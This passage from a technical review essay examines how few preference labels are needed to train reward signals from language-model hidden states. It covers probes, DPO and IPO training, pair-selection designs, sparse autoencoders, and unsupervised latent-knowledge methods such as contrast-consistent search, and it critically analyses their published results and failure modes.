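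Galatolo and Beloucif count two wins out of three for the probe over the classifier, but the probe's 1.2-point lead on HH-RLHF is smaller than its margin of error of 1.6 points. Each method wins one of the other two comparisons by more than the probe's margin of error, so a fairer count is one clear win each. Chosen and rejected answers are easiest to tell apart in Nectar, which may be why 500 labels were enough for fine-tuning to do well there.

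This small model did no better than chance when asked which answer was better, although a probe could partly predict the preferred answer from its hidden states. Larger models are better at judging. Gemma 3 4B labelled 85.0% of Nectar pairs correctly when asked directly, without any training labels, while a probe on the pretrained version reached 77.7%. On HH-RLHF the probe did better, with 58.2% against 51.2% for asking. Nectar's labels came from GPT-4 and HH-RLHF's from people, so the probe seems most useful where the target preferences differ from those of language models, which is also the case Galatolo and Beloucif designed it for.

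They also checked whether the models had simply memorised the labels. A probe on Llama 2, which came out four months before Nectar, still reached 78.3%.

At 57.7% accuracy, the probe mislabels about 21,000 of 50,000 pairs. Keeping only the pairs on which it was most confident barely improved the labels. Its mistakes were concentrated among pairs with answers of similar length on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, but among pairs with answers of different lengths on Nectar, which suggests that the probe relied partly on length there.

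### What 500 labels are worth in training

Galatolo and Beloucif mostly use direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train on these labels, which needs no separate reward model. DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to that of the rejected one, measuring both against the starting model. Qwen 2.5 14B Instruct then compares the answers of each pair of trained models to 500 prompts, with ties allowed.

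In the central experiment, one copy of a model was trained on 50,000 HH-RLHF pairs labelled by a probe, which had itself been trained on 500 true labels. Other copies were trained directly on 500 to 50,000 true labels. The table gives the share of prompts on which the probe-trained copy won minus the share on which it lost, in percentage points.

| Model | 500 true labels | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
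|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | +18.4 | +6.0 | −21.0 | −21.2 | −34.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.4 | −6.4 | −26.4 | −39.4 | −43.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +11.0 | +6.0 | −17.6 | −35.6 | −27.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | +3.4 | +6.0 | −13.0 | −32.0 | −36.8 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | −2.8 | +2.2 | −32.2 | −46.8 | −46.0 |

With 500 prompts, chance alone can produce a gap of about 7 points, so with equal numbers of labels the probe clearly helped two models and made no clear difference to the other three. When direct training used 1,000 true labels, all five comparisons were close to even, and when it used 2,500, it was well ahead on every model. Galatolo and Beloucif put the crossover between 1,000 and 2,500 labels, although the probe was already slightly behind on Gemma at 1,000. Using a probe with 500 labels therefore worked about as well as direct training on 1,000 labels, or perhaps somewhat more, which reduces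 the number of labels needed by a factor of two to five.

The 100-fold figure compares 500 labels with 50,000, but direct training gained little from the last 45,000. On average, the probe-trained models trailed models trained directly on 5,000 true labels by 35 points and those trained on 50,000 by 37 points.

Even the advantage at 500 labels may partly reflect the training schedule. Galatolo and Beloucif list one pass through the data for all their preference training, in batches of 64, with a learning rate that rises to its full value over 100 updates. So 500 pairs give eight updates, all at a small fraction of the full rate, while 50,000 pairs give about 780. For Llama 3.2 3B, the probe-trained copy beat the directly trained one by 11 points and the untrained starting model by 12.6, so direct training on 500 labels had hardly changed the model. It did change Qwen 3 14B, where the same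 two margins were 18 and 52 points. Direct training with several passes through the 500 labels would be a stronger baseline.

They also varied the probe's budget from 10 to 1,000 labels and compared each resulting model with its starting point. Performance began to rise after 100 labels. The trained model won or tied about 77% of the time at 250 labels and 81% at 500, with smaller gains beyond that, which they describe as a plateau. But the rise from 77% to 81% could be due to chance, given that they tested on 500 prompts. The measure also counts ties as successes, so a model unchanged by training would score 100%.

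The judge may also be unreliable. Qwen 3 14B, a newer relative of the judge, agreed with only 47.2% of HH-RLHF's human labels. If the judge is no better, these comparisons are little evidence of which model has learned HH-RLHF's preferences.

### When random labels win

Galatolo and Beloucif repeated the comparison on all three datasets with three other training methods, IPO, CPO and KTO. IPO is a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the two answers instead of widening it indefinitely. They recommend IPO as the method most tolerant of a probe's errors, because models trained with IPO on probe labels often matched or beat models trained on 50,000 true labels.

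They also trained models on random labels as a control, and the results change how the comparisons should be interpreted. The next table shows, for each of three datasets, for how many of five models the probe-trained version won more often than it lost.

| Training method | Probe labels beat 50,000 true labels | Probe labels beat random labels |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| CPO | 0 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
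| KTO | 1 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| IPO | 8 of 15 | 3 of 15 |

With IPO, models trained on probe labels lost to those trained on random labels in all ten comparisons on Nectar and UltraFeedback, often by a wide margin. The oddest result came from Llama 3.2 1B on Nectar, where the model trained on probe labels beat the one trained on true labels by 73% to 1% but lost to the one trained on random labels by 69% to 12%. Random labels therefore appear to have produced the best model in this case, and true labels the worst.

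A likely explanation is that IPO, at the settings used, was damaging the models. Random labels train the model toward a gap in one direction on half the pairs and in the opposite direction on the other half, so the best fit is no gap, which leaves the model near its starting point. Informative labels push it consistently in one direction and so do more harm if the training itself is faulty. On HH-RLHF, IPO with probe labels left two of the five models worse than before training. If so, IPO with probe labels would have compared well with IPO on true labels because the models trained on true labels were damaged too, and the comparison would not be evidence of tolerance for label errors.

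DPO's results are more informative because true labels usually do best, followed by probe labels and then random ones, as expected. Probe labels contain usable information about preferences, but across all four methods they beat 50,000 true labels in only 9 of 60 comparisons.

In a human evaluation, four annotators judged 250 pairs of answers across six comparisons. They preferred Llama 3.2 3B trained with IPO on probe labels to the version trained on true labels, by 76% to 19%, and to the version trained on random labels, by 53% to 26%. Galatolo and Beloucif say that people and the automatic judge agreed on direction in all six comparisons, but when ties are ignored, the judge had favoured the opposite side in these two, by 45% to 34% and by 54% to 28%. People and the judge did agree that DPO with probe labels loses to DPO with 50,000 true labels. With about 42 judgements per comparison,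 the human results are too few to overturn the judge's results for IPO, but the disagreement is another reason to distrust the judge.

### Preferences the model was not tuned towards

Needing fewer labels matters most for groups whose preferences no large dataset records. Galatolo and Beloucif found that tuning brought chosen and rejected answers closer together on PRISM. They conclude from this that alignment erases the signal for less common preferences and that tuned models judge those preferences poorly.

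Their results on standard datasets make that inference doubtful. On those datasets, tuning moved the two kinds of answer further apart but in most cases changed the probe's accuracy by less than 3 points, so moving them closer together would not necessarily reduce accuracy much. The accuracy of probes on the tuned models' PRISM states would show whether the inference is right, but they do not report it.

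They also tested the whole method on one PRISM group, people aged 18 to 24 in Africa. They fitted a probe to 500 of the group's labels, used it to label the full dataset of about 27,000 pairs, and trained two models on the result with each of the four training methods. For comparison, they trained models directly on all the labels available from the group. They used a small text-embedding model to measure how close each model's answers came to those the group had preferred, because a judge model would have introduced its own preferences.

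The probe-trained models came closer in six of eight cases, not the seven stated in the text. The largest improvement, for Gemma 3 4B with IPO, was 29%, but that is a rise of 0.058 from a similarity of about 0.2, where 1 means the embeddings point the same way. Similar wording or subject matter could explain the rise, and nobody from the group judged the answers, so this is weak evidence that the method serves such a group.

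### Cheap labels against good ones

Labels from probes, hurried workers and small language models are cheap but often wrong. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) studied how to divide a fixed budget between such labels and good ones. They used yes-or-no tasks with known answers, such as science questions and reading comprehension, so their results apply to preferences only by analogy.

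One study priced a good label at $1, in a notional currency, and a cheap one at $0.50, $0.10 or $0.01. A small model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B, supplied the cheap labels. Llama 3 8B trained on the cheap labels first and then on the good ones. With cheap labels at $0.10, the best plan depended on the budget.

- At $64 or less, it was best to buy only cheap labels.
- At $256 to $512, it was best to buy many cheap labels and some good ones.
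- At $1,024 or more, it was best to buy only good labels.

Cheap labels move the model in roughly the right direction until it has learned all it can from them. After that, each dollar improves the model more if it is spent on good labels. A small budget runs out before this point, while a large one buys enough good labels that the cheap ones aren't needed. The pattern was much the same at the other two prices.

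The next table gives average accuracy on three of the tasks, each at the best mix of labels for the budget.

| Budget | Plain training | With two examples in the prompt | With good labels spent on uncertain cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 63% | 60% |
| $65 | 70% | 75% | 70% |
| $257 | 77% | 77% | 79% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 84% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 88% | 87% |

With a budget of $257, plain training worked best when 90% of the labels were cheap, or about 1,200 cheap labels and 135 good ones. Putting two solved examples before each question raised accuracy by up to 5 points at no extra cost, and the reliability of the examples' own labels made little difference. Mallen and Belrose think the examples make the task more prominent in the model's hidden states. If so, adding examples might also help a probe.

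Larger models needed fewer labels. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, 256 or even 1,024 good labels did not reliably bring out what Llama 3 8B knew, but they brought out most of what Llama 3 70B knew. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, reached 92% with ten examples, the fewest that OpenAI's service allowed. It is only loosely comparable to the Llama models, because its earlier training may have prepared it for such questions and it used its existing output layer, while the Llama models started with a new one. These results also may not apply to preferences, because a large model may know the answer to a science question without knowing what a particular group of people prefers.

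These budgets leave out the 8,000 true labels used to train the small labelling model, which would cost $8,000 at the same rate. Leaving them out is reasonable if the model stands in for careless human workers. Anyone who has to build a labeller must count the labels used to train it, as Galatolo and Beloucif do with the 500 labels they use to train the probe. Mallen and Belrose's procedure also suggests a variant of the probe method, in which the model trains first on the probe's 50,000 labels and then on the 500 true ones. Galatolo and Beloucif did not try this.

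Later work on other kinds of text supports mixing human labels with a model's labels, provided the model is good enough. *Self-Train, Then Buy* (2026) trained a small hate speech classifier on human labels and labels from a Llama model. With 200 to 800 human labels, the classifier did better than the best method that used no human labels. When human labels were few, adding the model's labels mattered much more than choosing which examples people should annotate. But when a one-billion-parameter model supplied the labels, the mixture did worse than human labels alone.

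Classifiers trained on a language model's labels may score lower than those trained on human labels, even when they get many more labels. In *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (2026), classifiers trained on 1,497 human labels scored 2.9 to 3.3 points higher than classifiers trained on the same number of model labels. Using 7.6 times as many model labels narrowed the gap to between 1.1 and 2.3 points. Many buyers would accept the lower scores because all the model's labels together cost less than $0.70.

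In another approach, experts label only the cases a model is unsure about. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025) gives a way to do this that guarantees, with high probability, that at most a chosen fraction of the final labels are wrong. It saves money only if the model's uncertainty predicts its mistakes well. Galatolo and Beloucif's probe seems poorly suited to this, because filtering by its confidence hardly improved its labels.

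### Small reward models on stored hidden states

Galatolo and Beloucif use their probe to produce training labels, but a predictor on frozen states can also serve directly as a reward model. Sun and colleagues compared such a predictor with fine-tuned reward models, using 500 to 10,000 labeled pairs. Their predictor was the small three-layer network described earlier, which took stored hidden states from Gemma 2B as input. The fine-tuned models were GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and Gemma 2B itself with LoRA. Sun and colleagues took the labels from an existing reward model and added errors to them.

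The small network beat the fine-tuned GPT-2 at every budget and error rate. It matched or beat Gemma 2B when labels were few or very noisy. On prompts from HH-RLHF's harmlessness collection, the small network and Gemma 2B performed about equally throughout. On the helpfulness collection, Gemma 2B did better overall and gained more from extra and cleaner labels. This fits the theory above, in which fine-tuning can repair imperfect features but needs enough good labels. The small network's results also varied less from run to run, which matters to someone who can collect only one set of labels.

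In *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), a linear reward model picked the preferred answer in 66% of HH-RLHF pairs, compared with 62% for a fully fine-tuned GPT-2. This lead means little because GPT-2 is a weak baseline. The two predictors also differed in both the features they could use and whether training could change those features, so the comparison can't separate the effects of these differences.

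Whether the small network needs to be nonlinear also depends on the number of labels. With 32,000 training pairs, Kirin's network for scoring single replies reached 64.9%, 3.3 points above the linear probe, and about one point of that gain came from compressing the hidden states first. With 500 labels, the extra parameters could hurt accuracy more than they help. Neither Kirin nor Galatolo and Beloucif compared linear and nonlinear networks with that few labels.

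### Choosing which pairs to label

Most of these experiments label pairs at random. Choosing them well could make a fixed budget go further, and the statistics of experimental design offer a way to choose. For a linear probe, each labelled pair contributes

p(1 − p) × x xᵀ

to a table of numbers called the Fisher information matrix. Here x is the difference between the two hidden states and p is the predicted chance that the first answer wins. A pair contributes a lot if its answers differ strongly in some direction and the outcome is hard to predict.

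A D-optimal design picks the batch of pairs that maximizes the determinant of this matrix. Suppose ten labels are divided between two perpendicular directions, and all the pairs are equally informative. The determinant is then proportional to the product of the two counts, which is 25 for an even split, 9 for nine and one, and 0 for ten and zero. The design therefore spreads labels over directions. It also tends to avoid comparisons with an obvious winner, because the factor p(1 − p) is small for them.

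Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, tested eight selection rules on HH-RLHF prompts with three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. In each round, a rule chose 125 to 1,000 pairs from a pool of about 20,000, a gold reward model labelled them, and Shen and colleagues retrained a small network that takes stored hidden states as input. They applied the D-optimal rule to the network's last layer, where the score is linear. Networks trained on the pairs this rule chose ranked 500 answers per prompt more accurately than networks trained with the other rules, and picked better answers from them. The results were also more stable across repeated runs.

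Smaller batches with more frequent retraining worked better for this rule. Every rule also improved when it could pair answers to different prompts, though people may not be able to label such pairs reliably. A reward model can score a recipe and a legal explanation on one scale, but a person may have no settled view on which is the better answer. Labels may also be unreliable for close calls, which the D-optimal rule favours and people find hardest.

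In their 2025 review, Sun and van der Schaar treat this as the principled alternative to rules of thumb. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, propose a method that is more practical for human labelling because it chooses every pair in advance and needs no retraining between rounds. Since answers are easy to generate, they propose generating many for each prompt and sending only the most informative pairs to annotators. Their rule gives priority to the weights that most affect the model's quality after DPO training, whereas a D-optimal rule aims to estimate all the weights precisely. They prove an upper and a lower bound on the loss in that quality, and both depend on the choice of pairs through the same matrix. In experiments on film reviews and HH-RLHF, their designs needed fewer labels than common rules of thumb.

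Choosing which examples to label probably brings a modest gain when the budget is very small. In Mallen and Belrose's experiments, asking for good labels on the most uncertain cases improved results by 2 points at one budget and not at all at the others in the table, and *Self-Train, Then Buy* found that the model's labels mattered more. Selection also relies on a fitted predictor or informative hidden states, and a predictor fitted to the first few dozen labels estimates its own uncertainty poorly.

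### Sparse features

If a model's features were already separated into meaningful concepts, a few labels might be enough to pick out the right ones. A sparse autoencoder, a network trained without labels, is meant to provide this separation. It represents each hidden state as a combination of a few features drawn from thousands or even a million. Some of these features respond to recognisable things, such as mentions of living rooms.

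Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether sparse autoencoder features help on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, mostly with Gemma 2 9B. For each task, they took the 16 or 128 features whose averages differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared a toolkit of five ordinary methods for reading hidden states with one that also included the sparse features. They used validation data to choose a method from each toolkit, then measured its accuracy on separate test data.

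The sparse features brought no average improvement at any budget from 2 to 1,024 training labels. They also didn't help when one class was rare. Kantamneni and colleagues found no benefit over ordinary logistic regression when they flipped up to half the labels at random. On eight tests with changed inputs, sparse features often did worse. A feature that identified the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English did not respond to the French translation.

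A sparse feature helped with bad labels in one case. In CoLA, a dataset of sentences marked as grammatical or not, the combined vote of three language models differed from about a quarter of the labels. A single sparse feature had roughly the same overall accuracy as logistic regression but did much better on the disputed sentences. A predictor with only one feature has little capacity to fit the labellers' mistakes. But ordinary logistic regression also exposed the faulty labels, so finding them did not require sparse features.

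None of the 113 tasks involved predicting which of two answers people prefer, so these features might still help with preferences. But the hope described earlier was to pick one concept from a ready-made list. That works only if the list contains the concept, and these features often seem to miss it or capture only part of it. For now, someone with few labels has no good reason to use these features instead of an ordinary linear probe.

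### What an equal budget compares

Comparing methods at a fixed label budget is fair only if the budget counts every label each method uses. Mallen and Belrose count the validation labels they use to decide when to stop training. Galatolo and Beloucif used 500 held-out examples to choose the learning rate for preference training but did not count them. If those examples had true labels, a community following the same recipe would need 1,000 labels in total.

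The ranking also comes from only one number of labels and one source of cases. In an experiment described below, which used 40,000 labels, a head trained on a frozen model performed worse than fine-tuning. Most of the tests here draw their prompts and answers from the same collection as the training pairs, so a predictor can rely on a shortcut in that collection without scoring lower.

These experiments also provide little evidence about optimisation. In Galatolo and Beloucif's method, the probe labels a fixed set of answers before training begins, so the model never searches for new answers that the probe overrates. Sun and colleagues and Shen and colleagues test this more directly by picking the best of 500 answers, which does favour answers that the predictor overrates. But they used the same gold reward model to train and grade their predictors, so errors in that model's own judgements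 would not show up in the grades. Under stronger optimisation, 500 labels may be too few, because experiments described below found a threshold near 2,000 comparisons.

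## Experiments without labels for the judgement that matters

Some preferences have no labels, and some labels are worthless because nobody available can judge the answers. Latent-knowledge methods try to read what a model represents as true or better, using few or no labels for the question of interest. Some look for structure in unlabelled hidden states, while others fit a probe on an easier task, where people can be sure of the labels, and apply it to a harder one. Researchers have tested these methods mostly on questions with factual answers, so much of the evidence applies to preferences only by analogy.

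### Contrast pairs

A contrast pair for a preference might consist of the text "Is reply A better than reply B? Yes" and the same text ending in "No". In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) run a language model on both texts and store the hidden state at the last token of each. The two states differ mainly because the texts end in different words and because one text is true and the other false. The final word alone doesn't show which reply is better, so Burns and colleagues remove its effect by subtracting the average "Yes" state from each "Yes" state and the average "No" state from each "No" state. Subtracting a single overall average from every state would leave the two groups as far apart as before.

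Suppose the "Yes" state for a question is s + u + tv and the "No" state is s − u − tv. Here s is what the two texts share, u is the effect of the final word, v is the direction for truth, and t is 1 if "Yes" is correct and −1 if "No" is. The difference between the states is 2u + 2tv. Centring the "Yes" states and the "No" states on their own means subtracts the average difference, 2u + 2mv, where m is the average of t, and leaves 2(t − m)v. When half the correct answers are "Yes", m is 0 and the remaining difference is ±2v, which depends only on which answer is correct. When every correct answer is "Yes", m is 1 and the remaining difference is 0, because centring has removed the effect of truth along with that of the final word.

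Comparisons between two replies are easy to balance. Randomly ordering each pair puts the better reply first about half the time, so m is close to 0. Judgements of single replies, such as whether a reply is harmful, can't be balanced without knowing the answers.

### Contrast-consistent search and principal components

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) fits a linear probe followed by a sigmoid, so that the probe turns each centred hidden state into a probability that the text is true. Write p for the probability given to the "Yes" text and q for the one given to the "No" text. Burns and colleagues choose the weights that minimise the average, over all pairs, of

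(p − (1 − q))² + (min(p, q))².

The consistency term, on the left, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could achieve that by always giving 0.5, so the confidence term adds a penalty unless at least one probability is close to 0. If p = 0.9 and q = 0.2, the penalties are 0.01 for inconsistency and 0.04 for lack of confidence. If both are 0.5, the total penalty is 0.25. To answer a question, the probe averages p and 1 − q, which gives 0.85 in the first example.

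A simpler method, which doesn't use probabilities, subtracts the centred "No" state from the centred "Yes" state for each question and finds the first principal component of these differences, the direction along which they vary most. Questions whose differences fall on one side of zero along this direction get one answer, and the rest get the other. If truth is the main thing that still varies after centring, this direction should be close to the truth direction.

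Burns and colleagues tested both on ten datasets of film reviews, common-sense questions and similar material. The averages below cover five models of that period, including GPT-J and T5.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Asking the model, with answers balanced between the two options | 67.2% |
| First principal component | 70.1% |
| CCS | 71.2% |
| Logistic regression with labels | 83.7% |

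The labelled probe had about 600 labels for most datasets, and labels on that scale added about 12 points. CCS often needed very little unlabelled text, sometimes only a handful of pairs. When prompts to one model, UnifiedQA, began with absurd false answers, the accuracy of asking the model directly fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. Correct answers in the same position had a similar effect, though, so the prefix may have disrupted the model's output only because it was unusual.

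### What still takes labels

Neither method determines which side of zero means "Yes". Reversing the probe's weights gives the opposite answer to every question with the same loss. Burns and colleagues avoid the problem in their tests by reporting the higher of the two accuracies. They also suggest a way to settle the sign without labels. If two statements fall on opposite sides, one is false, so the statement that both are true is also false, and the side it falls on is the "false" side. This requires a model that handles such combined statements reliably.

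A few labels can be enough to determine the sign, but the number depends on the probe's accuracy. With a probe that is 70% accurate, 15 labels give the correct sign with 95% probability, but at 55% accuracy it takes about 270. Many of the preference probes described above were between 57% and 62% accurate, so determining the sign alone could use a noticeable part of a small labelling budget.

Labels also help to choose the layer and the prompt. Burns and colleagues used the last layer by default and later found that middle layers did better in two of their models. They could see this only by checking against true answers. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) tried three reasonable prompts on questions that invite common misconceptions. An instruction to interpret each question literally made the unsupervised probes noticeably more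 accurate, but nothing in the unlabelled data showed which prompt to trust.

### A direct test on wellbeing

*Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings* (Freire, Tan and colleagues, 2024) applied principal components to a judgement of value. It used the utilitarianism part of the ETHICS dataset, which *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020) introduced. The task is to score short scenarios so that the one people find more pleasant in each pair scores higher, much as a reward model scores answers. In one pair, someone eats either an apple that turns out to be sour or a laundry detergent pod.

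Freire and colleagues reduced each scenario's embedding, a vector from the model's last layer, to principal components and fitted a logistic regression to the labelled comparisons. With a single component, the regression can learn only that component's sign and a threshold. The first component of OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 picked the more pleasant scenario 73.9% of the time. BERT-large, a language model from 2018, reached 74.6% after fine-tuning on the whole training set of about 14,000 pairs. With 300 components, the best accuracy rose to 81.8%, but the regression then had to fit 300 weights to the labels.

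So for one component, about a dozen labels could have replaced the 14,000, since they only had to fix the sign. But this would have required knowing in advance which model and prompt to use. Freire and colleagues tested 14 models with five prompts each, on single scenarios and on pairs, and the 73.9% is among the highest of those results. With only one component, larger models in one family sometimes did worse than smaller ones.

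Freire and colleagues point out that the dataset also supplied supervision. Crowdworkers wrote the scenarios to isolate pleasantness, and other workers removed those that people disagreed about, so pleasantness is probably one of the main ways the scenarios differ. By contrast, chatbot replies can differ in length, tone, accuracy and format at once, and nobody has arranged for quality to be the largest difference. The labels also record what a typical person in the United States would find pleasant, which people disagree about much less than most questions of value. The study is therefore good evidence that a model can represent a widely shared value prominently, but weaker evidence that someone could find such a value using unlabelled chatbot replies.

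### The most prominent feature need not be the right one

Farquhar and colleagues prove that the CCS objective does not single out truth. A probe could instead track any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether a question contains an even number of letters. It would give the "Yes" text a probability of 1 and the "No" text 0 when the property holds, and the reverse when it doesn't. The two probabilities would always add up to 1 and the smaller would always be 0, so the loss would be zero, the lowest possible. The proof doesn't show that a linear probe could compute every such property, or that training would find it. But if CCS finds truth, the reason lies in how the model arranges its hidden states, because many other properties would also minimise the objective.

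Their experiments show one way this goes wrong. They asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, whether film reviews were positive or negative. In the altered version, the prompt described a character called Alice as an expert and included a randomly chosen opinion from her, either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative". CCS, the first principal component and a clustering method all predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict the review's sentiment. Centring doesn't remove her opinion because exactly one text in each contrast pair repeats her word, just as exactly one is true. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes may have detected only whether the label in the text matched Alice's word, which would make them even less like a measure of belief.

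Logistic regression trained with labels worked well in all their experiments, so the hidden states still contained the information about the reviews. Nothing in the unsupervised methods favoured that information over other features. CCS and the principal component also agreed with each other more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would, although only CCS uses the fact that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values. This suggests that the results of both methods depend mostly on the contrast pairs and on how prominent a feature is in the hidden states.

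Farquhar and colleagues think many features behave like truth, which would make it hard for a person to list them and pick the right one. They argue that a model that predicts text from the internet benefits from representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people. The same argument applies more strongly to preferences. A model trained on everybody's writing should benefit from representing what many kinds of people like, and each of these tastes is as consistent as any other.

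*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) also argues that centring removes the most prominent difference in a contrast pair, but that the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge. It proposes grouping the pairs into clusters and centring each cluster separately, which should remove a distracting feature that defines the clusters. A later test, described below, found no appreciable gain from this method.

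### Fitting on easy cases and testing on hard ones

If unlabelled data can't identify the right feature, labels from easy cases might. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built models whose output differs from the truth in a known way. They fine-tuned eight language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 datasets. The training answers were correct when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt, but had a systematic error when "Bob" appeared. In the addition dataset, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

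In the main test, Mallen and colleagues fitted a probe on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied it to the hardest quarter of Bob's. This imitates a case where people can label only simple questions and the model's answers to difficult ones are unreliable. Each probe's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. A probe fitted to Bob's errors scored 0.53, and one fitted to the truth in Alice's contexts scored 0.87. The table shows how much of that gap each method recovered on average.

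| Probe | Fitted on Alice's easy questions | Fitted on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs, with labels | 75% | not applicable |
| CCS | 54% | 15% |
| First principal component | 54% | 36% |

Labels on easy questions worked better than no labels, even for harder questions in a context where the model gave false answers. CCS and the principal component were designed to use unlabelled hard questions, but adding those questions made both methods much worse. However, both methods rarely switched to tracking what the model would output, and their performance on familiar questions predicted how well they would transfer. Labelled probes were less predictable, especially in later layers. Mallen and colleagues therefore propose using the earliest layer whose performance above chance on familiar questions is at least 95% of the best layer's.

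Variety in the prompts also hurt the unsupervised methods. With Mistral 7B, CCS recovered 67% of the gap at first, but roughly none of it when the questions were worded in ten or more different ways. Labelled logistic regression on contrast pairs fell only from 87% to 83%. Requests from real users vary far more than these reworded questions.

These probes used up to 4,000 easy examples, so the study doesn't show that a few easy labels are enough. Its definition of "easy" also carries over imperfectly to preferences. One could collect comparisons on which nearly everybody agrees, such as a clear answer against gibberish. But these examples might not separate what is good from what looks good, so a probe could learn to recognise fluency without learning how to judge the choices that divide people.

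### Three difficulties that standard tests leave out

Most tests of these methods use datasets in which truth is the most prominent feature, true and false examples are equally common, and every question has an answer. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets that lack each of these properties and ran their experiments on Llama 3.1 models with no tuning after pretraining.

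| Difficulty | Texts | What they changed | Model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| A more prominent feature | Pairs of solutions to school maths problems (GSM8K) | A professor's opinion, extra punctuation or a different tense marked one solution at random | 8B |
| A more prominent feature | Political statements (LIAR) | The prompt asked for factual correctness or for political leaning, which were uncorrelated | 8B |
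| A more prominent feature | Comments on news sites (Civil Comments) | The prompt asked for one quality, such as sexual explicitness, while another, such as toxicity, was also present | 8B |
| Unbalanced data | Maths solutions | The share of correct solutions ran from 0% to 100% | 8B |
| Unbalanced data | Sequences of computer commands, some of which install malware (Ctrl-Z) | 50%, 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe | 8B and 70B |
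| No factual answer | Maths solutions mixed with political claims about what ought to be done | The political claims had no correct label | 70B |

They compared CCS, the first principal component and several ways of prompting the model without labels. They also fitted a probe with labels from a much easier task, judging which of two numbers is larger. To see how well the model could do on the target task, they used probes and prompts with true labels for that task.

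**Prominent features.** Adding the professor's opinion lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation changed most results by less than 5 points, and a different tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that agreement with a person is more prominent in the model than grammar. On the political statements, almost every method tracked political leaning even with a prompt about factual correctness. On the news comments, with a prompt about sexual explicitness, almost every method tracked toxicity at least about as closely as explicitness. Centring by cluster, the remedy from *Cluster-norm*, did not noticeably help with the professor's opinion.

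This is a harder test than the one with Alice, because the political leaning and the toxicity occur naturally instead of being inserted. They are also the sort of quality that differs between replies people might compare.

**Unbalanced data.** In theory, centring should cause problems when nearly all the correct answers are the same. If 99% are "Yes", the variance along the truth direction falls to 4% of its value in balanced data, so another feature can easily become the first principal component. The maths results only partly support this. CCS and the principal component did much worse when every training solution was correct, but as well as before, or better, when every one was wrong. Perhaps the model represents some wrong solutions as more wrong than others, which would leave a usable difference after centring, but nobody has tested this.

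The command sequences gave a clearer result. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only the probe fitted on number comparisons scored above 0.75 on the ranking measure used for the quirky models. That probe, which was fitted without the unbalanced data, scored 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter model. In their own summary of the study, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues say that performance was already poor on balanced data because features such as length were more prominent than safety.

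### Confidence about questions with no factual answer

The mixture of maths and politics matters most for learning values. A solution to a maths problem is right or wrong, but a model cannot check a claim that the law should treat gun ownership as a fundamental liberty. Canavan and colleagues wanted each method to give correct solutions very high scores, wrong solutions very low ones and political claims scores in between.

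They measured this with relative confidence, which is the part of the total variance in scores that comes from variation among the maths solutions, when both kinds of text have equal weight:

relative confidence = ½ Var(maths scores) / Var(all scores).

Suppose maths solutions score 2 or −2, equally often. If every political claim scores 0, relative confidence is 100%. If political claims score 1 or −1, it is 80%. If they also score 2 or −2, it is 50%, which means equal confidence on both kinds of text. A gap between the average scores of the two kinds of text also lowers relative confidence.

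Every method without labels for the task scored below 60%, although some ranked correct maths solutions above wrong ones more than 80% of the time. CCS instead separated the texts by subject, giving maths one range of scores and politics another. Repeated prompting, which uses the model's own earlier answers as examples, ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct. A developer who checked that method on maths alone would see good accuracy and miss the problem.

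The design of CCS makes this failure likely. Among consistent pairs of probabilities, 0.5 and 0.5 has the highest loss, so the objective penalises predictions near 50% on every question. That is reasonable for facts, which are true or false even when nobody knows which. But when people are evenly split on a preference, 50% is the correct prediction, and a predictor that gives 99% for either option is badly wrong.

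The consequences would be worse if the scores were used as a reward. Training would push a model towards one side of a political question as firmly as towards correct sums, even though nobody had expressed that preference. Someone who wanted the predictor to represent conservatives, or a mixed group, would have no way to specify this, because the method takes no labels from them.

Labels could correct this. Canavan and colleagues fitted a probe with true labels for the maths and a target of 0.5 for the political claims, and its scores showed the intended pattern. The two kinds of question can therefore be distinguished from the hidden states, and what was missing was labels marking which questions have no settled answer. They did not test how few of these labels would be enough. School maths and political claims are also unusually easy to tell apart, as they acknowledge, whereas in ordinary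 conversation facts and values occur in the same reply.

### How far ensembles and easy labels helped

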